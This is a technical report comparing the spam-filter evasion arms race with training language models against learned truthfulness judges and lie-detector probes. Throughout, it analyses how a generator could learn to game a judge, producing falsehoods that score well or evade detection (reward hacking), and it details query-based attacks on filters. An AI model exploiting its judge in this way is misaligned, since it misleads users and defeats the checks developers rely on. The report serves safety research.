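# What the spam filtering arms race predicts about training language models against learned truthfulness judges

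## The question and the two feedback loops

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, and it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Developers who want fewer false sentences can train the model further and reward it for true answers, but they need a way to tell which answers are true. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often do this by comparing the result with a known answer or running the code. No comparable program exists for a page of biography. People can check the page, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that this is laborious, slow and expensive. So developers train the model on scores from a second learned system instead.

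The model in training is the generator, and its behaviour at a given moment is its policy. A truthfulness judge is any learned system that scores whether a text is true or honest. Training pushes the judge's score up, and the score can rise either because the generator makes fewer false claims or because it phrases or pads its claims so that the judge misses the false ones. The second case is evasion, a change that improves the judge's verdict without improving what the verdict is supposed to measure. Senders of junk email have evaded learned filters for over two decades, mostly by disguising their spam. Will a generator likewise learn to pass its judge instead of telling the truth? How relevant the history of spam is to this question depends on how similar the two situations are.

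Developers do not hire people to do the checking because there is too much of it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes one project that made tens of millions of calls to a judge. At five minutes per check, a person working without sleep would take about 95 years to do ten million. Thorough checking is slow even for machines. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) timed FActScore, a program that checks an answer claim by claim, at 198 seconds and about 52 searches per answer when the steps ran one after another. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, call computing the reward a bottleneck for factual questions, and their reward, which is faster to compute, cut total training time by a factor of 5.5 to 10.4. Training with factuality rewards has spread despite these delays. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares several published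 methods that each have their own factuality reward.

### How a statistical spam filter works

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham describes spending about six months writing filtering rules by hand before trying statistics. One rule, which looked for the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the legitimate mail. These two figures are the rule's true positive rate (the share of bad items a detector catches) and its false positive rate (the share of good items it wrongly flags). Further rules caught more spam, but the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter filters flagged more legitimate mail.

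Graham then took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word occurred in each pile. A word that turns up mostly in spam is evidence of spam, and a word that turns up mostly in ordinary mail is evidence against it. The standard way to add up such evidence is called naive Bayes. It is "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others once one knows which kind of message it is in. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the filter's score as a sum of logarithms:

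score = log( P(spam) / P(legit) ) + Σ log( P(Xᵢ | spam) / P(Xᵢ | legit) )

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each Xᵢ records whether a particular word is in the message, and its term in the sum compares how probable that value is in spam and in legitimate mail. The filter is therefore a list of word weights, positive for spammy words and negative for innocent ones, and a threshold score above which mail counts as spam.

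Three words from a message that Graham analysed show the arithmetic. In his data "madam" and "promotion" each indicated spam with probability 0.99, and "shortest" with probability 0.047. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the first term of the formula is zero, and a word with probability p has the weight log( p / (1 − p) ). That gives 4.6 for "madam", 4.6 for "promotion" and −3.0 for "shortest", for a total of 6.2. Graham's cut-off was a probability of 0.9, which is 2.2 on this scale, so a message with only these three words would go to the spam folder. Two more words as innocent as "shortest" would bring the total down to 0.2 and get the message delivered with its sales pitch intact, which is the idea of a good-word attack. (Graham's filter actually used the fifteen most telling words of each message. For this one they gave a probability of 0.9027, so it only just failed to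 get through.)

Lowering the threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail. Graham thought that for most users, losing a legitimate message was ten times worse than receiving a spam message. Anyone who agrees will set the threshold high and let some spam in.

The weights come from mail that recipients have labelled. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer users of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had marked as spam or legitimate. Graham proposed a second delete button, "delete-as-spam", so that each user's filter would keep learning from that user's own mail.

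### One training step against a judge

The generator assigns a probability to every answer it could give to a prompt. In one training step, it samples several answers and the judge scores each one. An update then adjusts the generator's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The next step samples from the adjusted generator.

A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the answers to one prompt with each other. Suppose the judge scores four answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the answers get credits of +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, and the update makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. Only the judge's scores can reflect whether an answer is true. If the answer that scored 0.9 is false but sounds authoritative, the update promotes it as much as it would a true answer with the same score.

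Developers usually add a brake. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out the usual objective while describing two methods of factuality training. Training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, π is the current policy and π₀ is a fixed reference model, typically the one from which training started. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two models have drifted apart. It is the average, over the answers that the current policy produces, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). Say the starting model would have given a certain answer once in a thousand tries and the trained model now gives it every second time. The log ratio for that answer is log 500, or about 6.2, and with β set to 0.1 the answer costs 0.62 points of reward. It has to score well to be worth that.

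This KL penalty is partly meant to prevent overoptimization, in which training optimizes an imperfect score so hard that the score keeps rising while true quality falls. However, it penalizes movement away from the generator's starting point at the same rate whether the generator is becoming more accurate or learning to fool the judge.

GRPO is an on-policy method, meaning the generator learns from answers it produces during training. Off-policy training uses a fixed set of answers. The usual example is direct preference optimization (DPO), which works from pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. Chen and colleagues built 3,700 such pairs. They sampled ten answers per question, scored them all with the fact-checking program VeriScore, and paired answers that differed widely in factual precision, the share of an answer's checkable claims that evidence supports. DPO then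 makes the better answer of each pair more likely relative to the worse one, with no further scoring by the judge. A coefficient β again controls how far the model may stray from the reference.

Under DPO, the generator can learn to exploit only those of the judge's mistakes that are already in the pairs. Under GRPO, it can produce a new kind of answer by chance, get a high score for it and produce more like it at the next step. Lowd and Meek make a similar distinction between passive spammers, who guess which words look innocent, and active spammers, who send test messages through the filter to see which get delivered. On-policy training resembles the active attack. DPO falls between the two, because its pairs contain verdicts from the judge but the generator cannot get more.

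### What a judge measures and what it can read

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if what it says matches what it believes. A model that learned a wrong date and repeats it is honest but not truthful. If it learned the right date but gives a different one because the prompt pressures it to, it is neither truthful nor honest.

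Jones and Bergen (2024) note in their review of the field, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, that philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether language models have beliefs. Here "belief" can mean whatever the model represents as true, if that can be measured. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first gave a model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They then asked it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. They counted a consistent answer as the model's belief and compared it with the earlier statement. Across 27 models, accuracy of belief rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A judge that measures accuracy is therefore a poor substitute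 for one that measures honesty, and vice versa.

Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as the standard, partly because it needs no theory of machine belief and partly because a system that benefits from saying something false can stay honest by coming to believe it. But they also acknowledge that nobody knows everything that is true, so every procedure for deciding what is true will make errors.

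Judges also differ in the information they use, and some read only the text. These are typically reward models, which learn from human or machine judgments to score each answer, or language models simply instructed to grade. These judges most closely resemble spam filters, because the writer controls everything they read. Chen and colleagues considered them inadequate for long factual answers, since even the best language models hallucinate (produce false statements of their own) when assessing such answers.

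Other judges, such as FActScore and VeriScore, split an answer into separate claims, search for relevant documents, and have a language model decide whether the documents support each claim. A confident tone should help a false claim less with these judges, though the verdict still depends on what the search returns and how well the language model reads it. Their main drawback is that they are slow. Chen and colleagues had to cut VeriScore's time from two minutes per answer to under five seconds before they could use it in on-policy training.

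A judge can also read activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. A small classifier that does this is called a probe. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a large model with web search to grade claims and corrections, then trained probes to imitate the grades. The probes were about 90 times cheaper to run than the grader. Because the grades concern factual support, the probes are aimed at truthfulness. A lie detector, by contrast, is a probe that learns to flag deceptive answers. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained one on examples of truthful and deceptive replies, counting a reply as deceptive if earlier text in the conversation directly contradicted it.

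This lie detector is mathematically similar to Graham's filter. It compares a weighted sum to a threshold, using activations instead of words. It also has the same trade-off between true and false positives. When Cundy and Gleave raised the permitted false positive rate from 0 to 25%, the true positive rate rose from about 35% to 99.8%.

In both projects, the probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processed the generator's text. The generator could therefore lower its risk of detection only by changing the words it wrote, not by changing its own internals.

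### The loops side by side

| | Email spam | Training against a truthfulness judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who adapts? | Spammers, who rewrite their mail | The generator, through updates to its weights |
| What feedback do they get? | Sales, and whether test messages get through | On-policy: a score for every sampled answer. Off-policy: a fixed set of verdicts |
| Who updates the judge? | The filter's operator, using labels from recipients | The developer, if anyone; the judge often stays fixed during training |
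| Who knows the truth? | The recipient, usually at a glance | Often nobody in the loop; sometimes an expert with time to check |

The first row leaves out a difference in incentives. A spammer has something to sell, and a message that passes the filter but no longer sells it is worthless, so the spammer has to disguise the pitch. A generator has no such content to preserve unless the reward favours it. If the reward depends only on the judge's score, a true answer does as well as a false one that the judge mistakes for true, and which of them training finds may depend on which is easier to produce. Rewards often depend on other things too, such as detail or a user's approval, and these can favour a falsehood. Cundy and Gleave deliberately created that conflict in their experiment by setting the reward for an undetected lie above the reward for the truth.

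Graham's remark that recipients recognise spam easily is relevant to both of the last two rows. When spam gets past the filter, the recipient can recognise it and press a button to report it, and the filter's next version learns from the mistake. Lowd and Meek report that some users mislabel messages or disagree about what spam is, but the correction still comes from outside the filter and takes almost no effort. When a false claim gets past a truthfulness judge during training, there is no recipient to report it. The claim receives a high score, and the update makes the generator more likely to repeat it.

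## What theory says about when optimization produces evasion

Theorists have mostly studied the spam filtering and language model training loops separately. For spam, they model the spammer's costs and gains and ask which disguises are worth making. For language models, they ask which policy would get the highest score. Both analyses compare the gain from a disguised falsehood with the gain from the alternative, although a spammer and a generator have very different alternatives.

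### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Adversary can change the features of a spam message, such as which words it contains, but cannot change legitimate mail. It gains when spam gets through and loses something for each change it makes. Classifier gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones, and it loses much more by blocking a legitimate message than by delivering spam.

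The players take turns. Classifier starts by training a naive Bayes filter on untouched mail, assuming that nobody will try to evade it. For each blocked message, Adversary then looks for the set of changes that would bring the score under the threshold at the lowest total cost, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. This is a version of the knapsack problem, because each change has a cost and lowers the score by a certain amount, and the combined reduction must cover the message's excess over the threshold. Exact solutions are hard to compute in general, but rounding the scores makes the problem manageable.

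Classifier then responds with a new filter. For each message that looks legitimate, the filter computes which spam messages Adversary would have disguised as exactly that message, and how common they originally were. If they were common enough, it blocks the message.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, which included 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each word added, so adding more than about 20 words to a message was not worthwhile. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 before the attack and all 481 after it. The filter designed to anticipate the attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. It made less difference when the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones, missing 164 messages compared with the ordinary filter's 408.

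This recovery depends on the strong assumption that each player knows everything about the other. Adversary knows every weight in the filter, and Classifier knows what each change costs the spammer. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely in practice. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that most later models kept the assumption even though adversaries try to conceal such information. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, offer a method that avoids it. The filter's operator guesses a range of costs and gains for the spammer, simulates many possible spammers, and weights each disguise by how often a simulated spammer would choose it.

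Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds. When spammers evaded the filter by adding words, the game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Once spammers use a good word heavily, the retrained filter stops counting it as a sign of legitimate email. Spammers then drop the word, the filter learns to count it as a good sign again, and spammers return to it.

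A spammer cannot turn spam into legitimate mail, so it can gain only by disguising it. A language model trained against a truthfulness judge can also earn a score by giving a true answer.

### How many queries an evader needs

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many test messages an active spammer needs. Their attacker starts with one blocked message and one delivered message, and looks for a message that passes the filter while staying as close as possible to the ideal sales pitch. Distance is the total penalty for the changes. The attacker does not have to reconstruct the filter to do this.

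For linear filters, such as naive Bayes, this is fairly easy. Suppose first that the features are continuous. The attacker changes the blocked message into the delivered one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The message is then close to the threshold, so the attacker can learn how heavily the filter weighs each feature by adjusting that feature until the verdict flips again. The best attack changes only the feature that shifts the score most per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get as close as desired to the lowest possible cost, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

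Word filters are harder because a word is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot make small adjustments. Even determining whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But the attacker doesn't need to know this. They can start from the delivered message and keep undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. Lowd and Meek proved that if all changes count equally, this procedure ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

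They ran it against two filters trained on the Hotmail messages. Depending on the filter and the word list, the median attack changed between 10 and 34 words and took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries. Even the worst result cost only 50% more than the optimum. (These figures leave out the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which the attacker never found a starting point near the threshold.)

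A spammer who sent hundreds of thousands of queries would be conspicuous, but *Beyond Reasoning* used tens of millions of judge calls. A generator searches less methodically than Lowd and Meek's attacker and spreads its queries over many different questions, but it often gets a graded score, while the spammer gets only a yes or no.

Later work extended the result beyond linear filters. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) covers any filter whose blocked or passing messages form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A neural network may not have this property, so the guarantee does not apply to most truthfulness judges. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) also assumes that the filter does not change during the attack, which is more realistic for a fixed judge than for an email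 filter.

### Agents who can improve

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. Rios Insua and colleagues describe a version by Brückner and Scheffer in which the defender picks a predictive model, knowing that the attacker will study it and alter the data accordingly. A developer who fixes a judge and then trains a generator against it also moves first.

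Research on strategic classification applies this idea to people. In the usual model, which *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) sets out, a person with features x knows the decision rule f and picks the change a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a, x), where c is the cost of the change. Early models treated every such change as manipulation, even though a job applicant facing an automated screen might respond by learning to program. The 2019 paper uses causality to distinguish improvement from gaming. Improvement changes something that affects the quality the rule is meant to predict, while gaming changes only features that are merely correlated with that quality. By this definition, adding good words to spam is gaming.

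Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when an evaluator can make improvement a better choice than gaming the evaluation. In their example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If both count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of either shortcut adds 3, so the student studies, even though a shortcut would raise either score faster.

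If studying added only 1 point to each mark, no grading scheme could get the student to study. The student could get the same two points with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and have 20 minutes left. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, in general, an evaluator can induce an activity if and only if no mix of other activities produces marks at least as high with less effort. If some scheme that rewards higher marks can induce the activity, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

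For a truthfulness judge, this suggests combining checks that each take a different trick to fool. A false biography might pass a tone check by sounding confident and a source check by citing a loosely related page, but a true one could pass both without either trick. The benefit disappears if one trick fools every check.

Designing incentives that encourage real improvement takes knowledge that the evaluator may not have. According to *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), earlier work showed that encouraging improvement is at least as hard as causal inference, because the evaluator has to know which features matter and which only correlate with what matters. Later models, such as the one in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), let people choose between gaming and improving while the evaluator anticipates their choice. *Sequential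 Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) finds that a series of increasingly difficult and rewarding tests can make improvement the better long-run choice even when gaming is easier at each step.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training does not give the generator a budget of effort. The closest thing to a cost is the KL penalty, which makes it possible to calculate the best policy exactly. For a single prompt, training maximizes the average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Define a new policy

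π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*. The optimal policy is therefore the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, call this an exponential tilt. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, writes it as a ratio between two outputs, which is easier to use here:

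π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Suppose 60% of a starting model's answers are true, 2% are false but pass the judge, and 38% are false and caught by the judge. If all answers of one kind get the same score, the formula applies to each kind as a whole.

In case 1, the judge gives 1 to true answers and to the falsehoods it misses, and −1 to the falsehoods it catches. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the shares of the first two groups by e¹⁰ and the share of the third by e⁻¹⁰. Caught falsehoods practically vanish, while true answers and missed falsehoods keep their original ratio of 60 to 2, so about 97% of the generator's answers are true.

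In case 2, a falsehood that passes the judge earns a reward of 2. The extra point comes from outside the judge, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. True answers still make up 85% of the total at β = 1, but only about 0.1% at β = 0.1. True answers and passed falsehoods are equally common when e^(1/β) equals their starting ratio of 30, at β = 1/ln 30, or about 0.29.

Case 3 has no outside payoff. The judge overrates the falsehoods it passes and scores them 1.2. The advantage is a fifth as large as before, so the crossover β is also a fifth of its previous value, about 0.06.

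| Scores for true, passed false and caught false answers | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: 1, 1, −1 | 89% true | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Case 2: 1, 2, −1 | 85% | 52% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Case 3: 1, 1.2, −1 | 89% | 94% | 80% | 35% | 0.1% |

The crossover is the point where evasion's extra score equals its extra penalty. Moving nearly all answers into the evasive group, which started at 2%, incurs a penalty of β · ln 50, or 3.9β. Moving them into the truthful group, which started at 60%, incurs a penalty of only 0.5β. Evasion therefore wins if it scores more than 3.4β higher than truth.

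Case 3 is also a small example of overoptimization. As β falls from a high value, the share of true answers rises, peaks at about 94% when β is near 0.42, and then declines, while the average score keeps rising. The peak comes when the average score reaches 1. True answers score above average before that point and below average after it, so further optimization makes them rarer.

Optimization therefore produces evasion when falsehood outscores truth by enough to offset the extra movement it requires. That advantage can come from an outside payoff for falsehood, as it does for spammers, or from the judge's errors, even if the generator has no motive to deceive.

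Ties between true and false answers are less safe than case 1 suggests. The penalty preserves the starting ratio between answers with equal scores, and true answers prevailed in case 1 because they were thirty times more common at the start. On a hard question, the starting model might give 5% true answers, 20% falsehoods that pass and 75% falsehoods that the judge catches. With the scores of case 1 and a small β, training would produce 20% true answers and 80% falsehoods, even though the judge never scores a falsehood above the truth.

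### Errors that a generator can and cannot exploit

The judge in these examples looks excellent on the starting model's answers. It catches 38 of every 40 false ones and flags no true ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, seem to offer reassurance about such a judge. They analysed GRPO with a judge that makes mistakes and found that the outcome depends on the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, a quantity known as Youden's index, J. If p is the share of wrong answers, then on average

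dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the scores vary. When J is positive, p shrinks towards zero, and mistakes by the judge only slow this down. When J is negative, wrong answers take over. For the judge above, J is 0.95, so the generator should end up almost perfectly truthful.

The model of Rad and colleagues conflicts with case 3 because it assumes that the judge's errors are random, so every false answer has the same 5% chance of passing. With case 3's scores, a false answer would then earn 0.05 × 1.2 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.89 on average, far below the 1 that a true answer earns, and the generator would have nothing to exploit. In case 3, the same 5% of false answers pass every time. If those answers share a feature, such as a phrase or a style of citation, the generator can learn to produce more of them.

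In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect judges and checking programs. They found that random errors mostly slowed learning, while false approvals that the model could learn to trigger sometimes stopped progress or made performance collapse, even when these approvals were rare at first. A judge's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to train against.

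Checking a sample of answers beforehand may not expose the problem either. Dandapanthula and colleagues analysed a model with K kinds of bad answer. Together these make up a share ε of the starting model's output, and the judge overrates them by γ. In this report's notation, bad answers become the majority of the optimized model's output when β falls below γ / ln( (1 − ε)/ε ), by the same calculation as in case 3. An expert who labels the starting model's answers seldom sees a bad one, so the number of labels needed to correct the judge grows roughly as K/ε. The number grows roughly as K if the expert instead labels answers chosen to cover what an optimized model might produce.

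### What the formula omits

The formula describes the best policy but not how training would find it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies the training process. In the simplest version of the model, each answer has its own adjustable weight, and training raises that weight at a rate equal to the answer's current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average.

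In case 2, this strongly favors truth at first. The starting model's average score is 0.26. Truth scores 0.74 above that and has a probability of 0.60, so training pushes it up at a rate of 0.44. A passed falsehood scores 1.74 above the average, but its probability is only 0.02, so its rate is 0.035. Training therefore pushes truth up about thirteen times as fast at first, even though the optimum at β = 0.1 consists almost entirely of falsehoods.

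The head start can last. Shang and colleagues proved that when a fairly good answer is much more likely than the best one, training can concentrate on the fairly good answer and stay there for an arbitrarily long time. They had in mind a model stuck on mediocre work, but when the judge overrates a falsehood, the truthful answer is the one with the second-highest score, and the developer wants training to stay there. Their proof leaves out the KL penalty and covers a single prompt with exact updates, so it shows that such delays can happen but not how long they would last in a real training run.

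Very rare tricks may never appear during training. Suppose a falsehood earns one point more than the truth, and the starting model produces it once in a million answers. At β = 0.05, the formula implies that the optimal policy produces it more than 99% of the time. But a run that samples 100,000 answers has about a 10% chance of producing it even once if its probability stays the same. Shang and colleagues proved that errors on sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect training within a given time, even with exact updates that account for every possible answer. However, the maximum probability for which this holds shrinks exponentially with training time.

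A trick can also become more likely when similar answers are rewarded, because answers share features in the fuller version of the model. A generator might therefore drift towards a perfectly deceptive biography without first producing one by chance, if each slightly vaguer or more padded version scores a little better than the last.

The same reasoning applies to truth. Rad and colleagues note that their version of training cannot create a kind of answer that the model never gives. If the generator has not learned someone's date of birth, it will rarely produce the right one, but it can easily produce a plausible guess or a vague sentence. Their analysis also suggests that without a KL penalty, GRPO does not preserve the ratio between equally rewarded answers, and the answer that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. When the generator has not learned the true answer,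 the most common one is probably not the true one.

### Goodhart's law and the limits of the penalty

Economists and computer scientists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The usual wording is Marilyn Strathern's: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, all of which can affect a truthfulness judge.

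Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four types. If a score is truth plus noise, the highest-scoring answers tend to be ones whose scores were raised by noise, so they are less accurate than their scores suggest. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches unusual answers, where the relationship between score and truth no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the optimizer changes something that only correlates with the goal, such as adding citations because accurate articles tend to have them. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent manipulates the measure to serve its own goal. Spam is adversarial from the start, but a generator can run into the other three types without having any goal of its own.

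The KL penalty mainly defends against the extremal kind, by keeping the generator close to answers that the starting model would give. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this defence can fail completely. Their result depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly, so very large errors are rare but not negligible.

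Suppose the probability that the judge overrates an answer by at least t points is 1/t². An error of at least 1,000 points then has a probability of one in a million. If a generator makes such answers 1% of its output, its average score rises by 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If it instead produces errors of a million points in one answer out of 100,000, it gains the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.00015. With ever larger and rarer errors, the gain can be made as large as desired with almost no divergence. True quality barely changes because nearly all the answers are the same as before, and raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, does not fix this.

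This strategy fails when errors are light-tailed. If the chance of an error of t points is e⁻ᵗ, a gain of 10 points requires a divergence of roughly 10 however large the errors are. Kwa and colleagues proved that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the true quality of the optimal policy grow without limit. They examined two reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. When they searched for strings of text that scored unusually well against one of them, the strings were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 for a gain of less than 0.03 points.

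Many truthfulness judges, such as those that measure factual precision, give scores within a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic version. Case 3 can still occur, since its largest score is 1.2. Independence fails there because the judge errs only on false answers, and relaxing the penalty eventually destroys truthfulness. But with bounded scores the choice of β matters, and a developer who could measure the truth would stop near β = 0.42.

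Other penalties discourage extreme concentration more strongly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes one that uses the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the change in probability. In the heavy-tailed example, both strategies would have a χ² divergence of about 100, so chasing larger and rarer errors would no longer reduce the penalty. The paper's own method trains a policy against the set of all judges whose scores correlate well enough with the truth. On the starting model's answers, the scores in case 3 have a correlation of 0.95 with truth, so that judge would probably belong to the set. So would a judge that gives the same falsehoods −1, and a generator that relied on those falsehoods would score badly with that judge.

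## Laboratory attacks on spam filters

In the game-theoretic models, a spammer disguises a message if delivering it is worth more than the effort of disguising it. Researchers who attack working filters in the laboratory measure that effort by counting the innocent words a message needs to get through and the test messages needed to find those words. Some also test how well the filter's operator can respond.

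Lowd and Meek trained two filters on their 500,000 Hotmail messages and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the following week. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other a maximum-entropy filter, a method also known as logistic regression. Maximum entropy also adds up word weights, but it adjusts them all together until they predict the labels as well as possible, whereas naive Bayes works out each one separately. With both thresholds set to flag 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam. (That false positive rate is high partly because users had mislabelled some of the mail.)

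### How many words it takes

To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 point above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam delivered. The lowest word weight in the naive Bayes filter was −0.133, so eight such words would be enough (8 × −0.133 = −1.06). In the maximum-entropy filter the lowest weight was −0.635, so two would be enough. A spammer who cannot see the weights will pick weaker words and need more of them, for example 100 if their weights average −0.01.

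Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam. The average dictionary word had a slightly positive weight in the naive Bayes filter, so 132 of them would have raised a message's spam score by one point. Spammers had already been padding their mail with random words, and the filters had learned to associate such words with spam. Common English words did lower the score, but a spammer would have needed about 850 to 2,100 of them.

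Lowd and Meek made a better guess using only public data. They compared word frequencies in ordinary English with those in a public archive of spam, and chose the words most typical of ordinary English. It took 112 of these words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 to get it past maximum entropy. They tried four word lists, and each figure is for the list that worked best against that filter. A spammer without feedback would not have known which list to choose. With the best list against naive Bayes, which came from Reuters news articles, it took 735 words to get half of the blocked spam past maximum entropy.

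Feedback reduced these numbers greatly. In the active attacks, the attacker first finds a message so close to the threshold that a single word changes the verdict, then uses it to test other words. A quick version keeps the first good words it finds, while a slower one also compares the words with each other and keeps the strongest.

| Attack | Words needed against naive Bayes | Words needed against maximum entropy |
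|---|---|---|
| Best list without feedback | 112 (no queries) | 149 (no queries) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| Strongest good words found | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

The filter that made fewer mistakes on ordinary mail was thus much easier to fool once the attacker could query it. It gave some words very large weights, and the attacker could find those words by querying it. Lowd and Meek trained another maximum-entropy filter with a stronger limit on the size of its weights. Attacks on it needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected that even tighter limits would make it less accurate on ordinary mail. Two filters are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer who chooses a truthfulness judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers may be choosing the one that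 is easier to exploit.

Whether 60,000 queries is a lot depends on what the attacker gains from them. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spam messages delivered, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. On-policy training requires no extra queries, because the developer already sends the generator's answers to the judge.

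### Passive and active attacks in other tests

Other early experiments on attacks without feedback had conflicting results. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that companies' opinions matched their commercial interests. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter said that added words defeated statistical filters, while a company that sold a statistical filter said the words had little effect.

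In 2004, Graham-Cumming tried two attacks on POPFile, a statistical spam filter. The first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second, an active attack, hid a remote image in each message to reveal whether it had arrived, then used the words from delivered messages to train a second filter. After 10,000 messages to one user, this produced a small set of words that could get spam through. The attack was impractical, and Graham-Cumming pointed out that users could stop it by turning off remote images.

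Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, found in 2004 that an attack without feedback could also succeed, depending on the filter. They made sets of 1,000 variants of a short advertisement for anti-spyware software by adding different numbers of either random dictionary words or common English words. A filter called CRM114 caught every variant. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did so for 984 of the 1,000 variants with 50 common words added. It passed 943 as legitimate with 100 common words, and all of them with 200. Dictionary words worked too, but it took about four times as many. Even after Wittel and Wu added the original advertisement to the training data, SpamBayes passed 735 of the variants with 100 common words.

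The success of dictionary words contradicts the other two experiments. Wittel and Wu suggested that the training mail or the filters' scoring methods might explain the difference. Graham-Cumming reported another objection: the test messages had very little of the header information (the sender, route and other technical details) that most statistical filters rely on heavily. All the variants also came from a single message. Guessing worked against some filters but not others, while feedback produced an effective word list in both experiments that allowed it.

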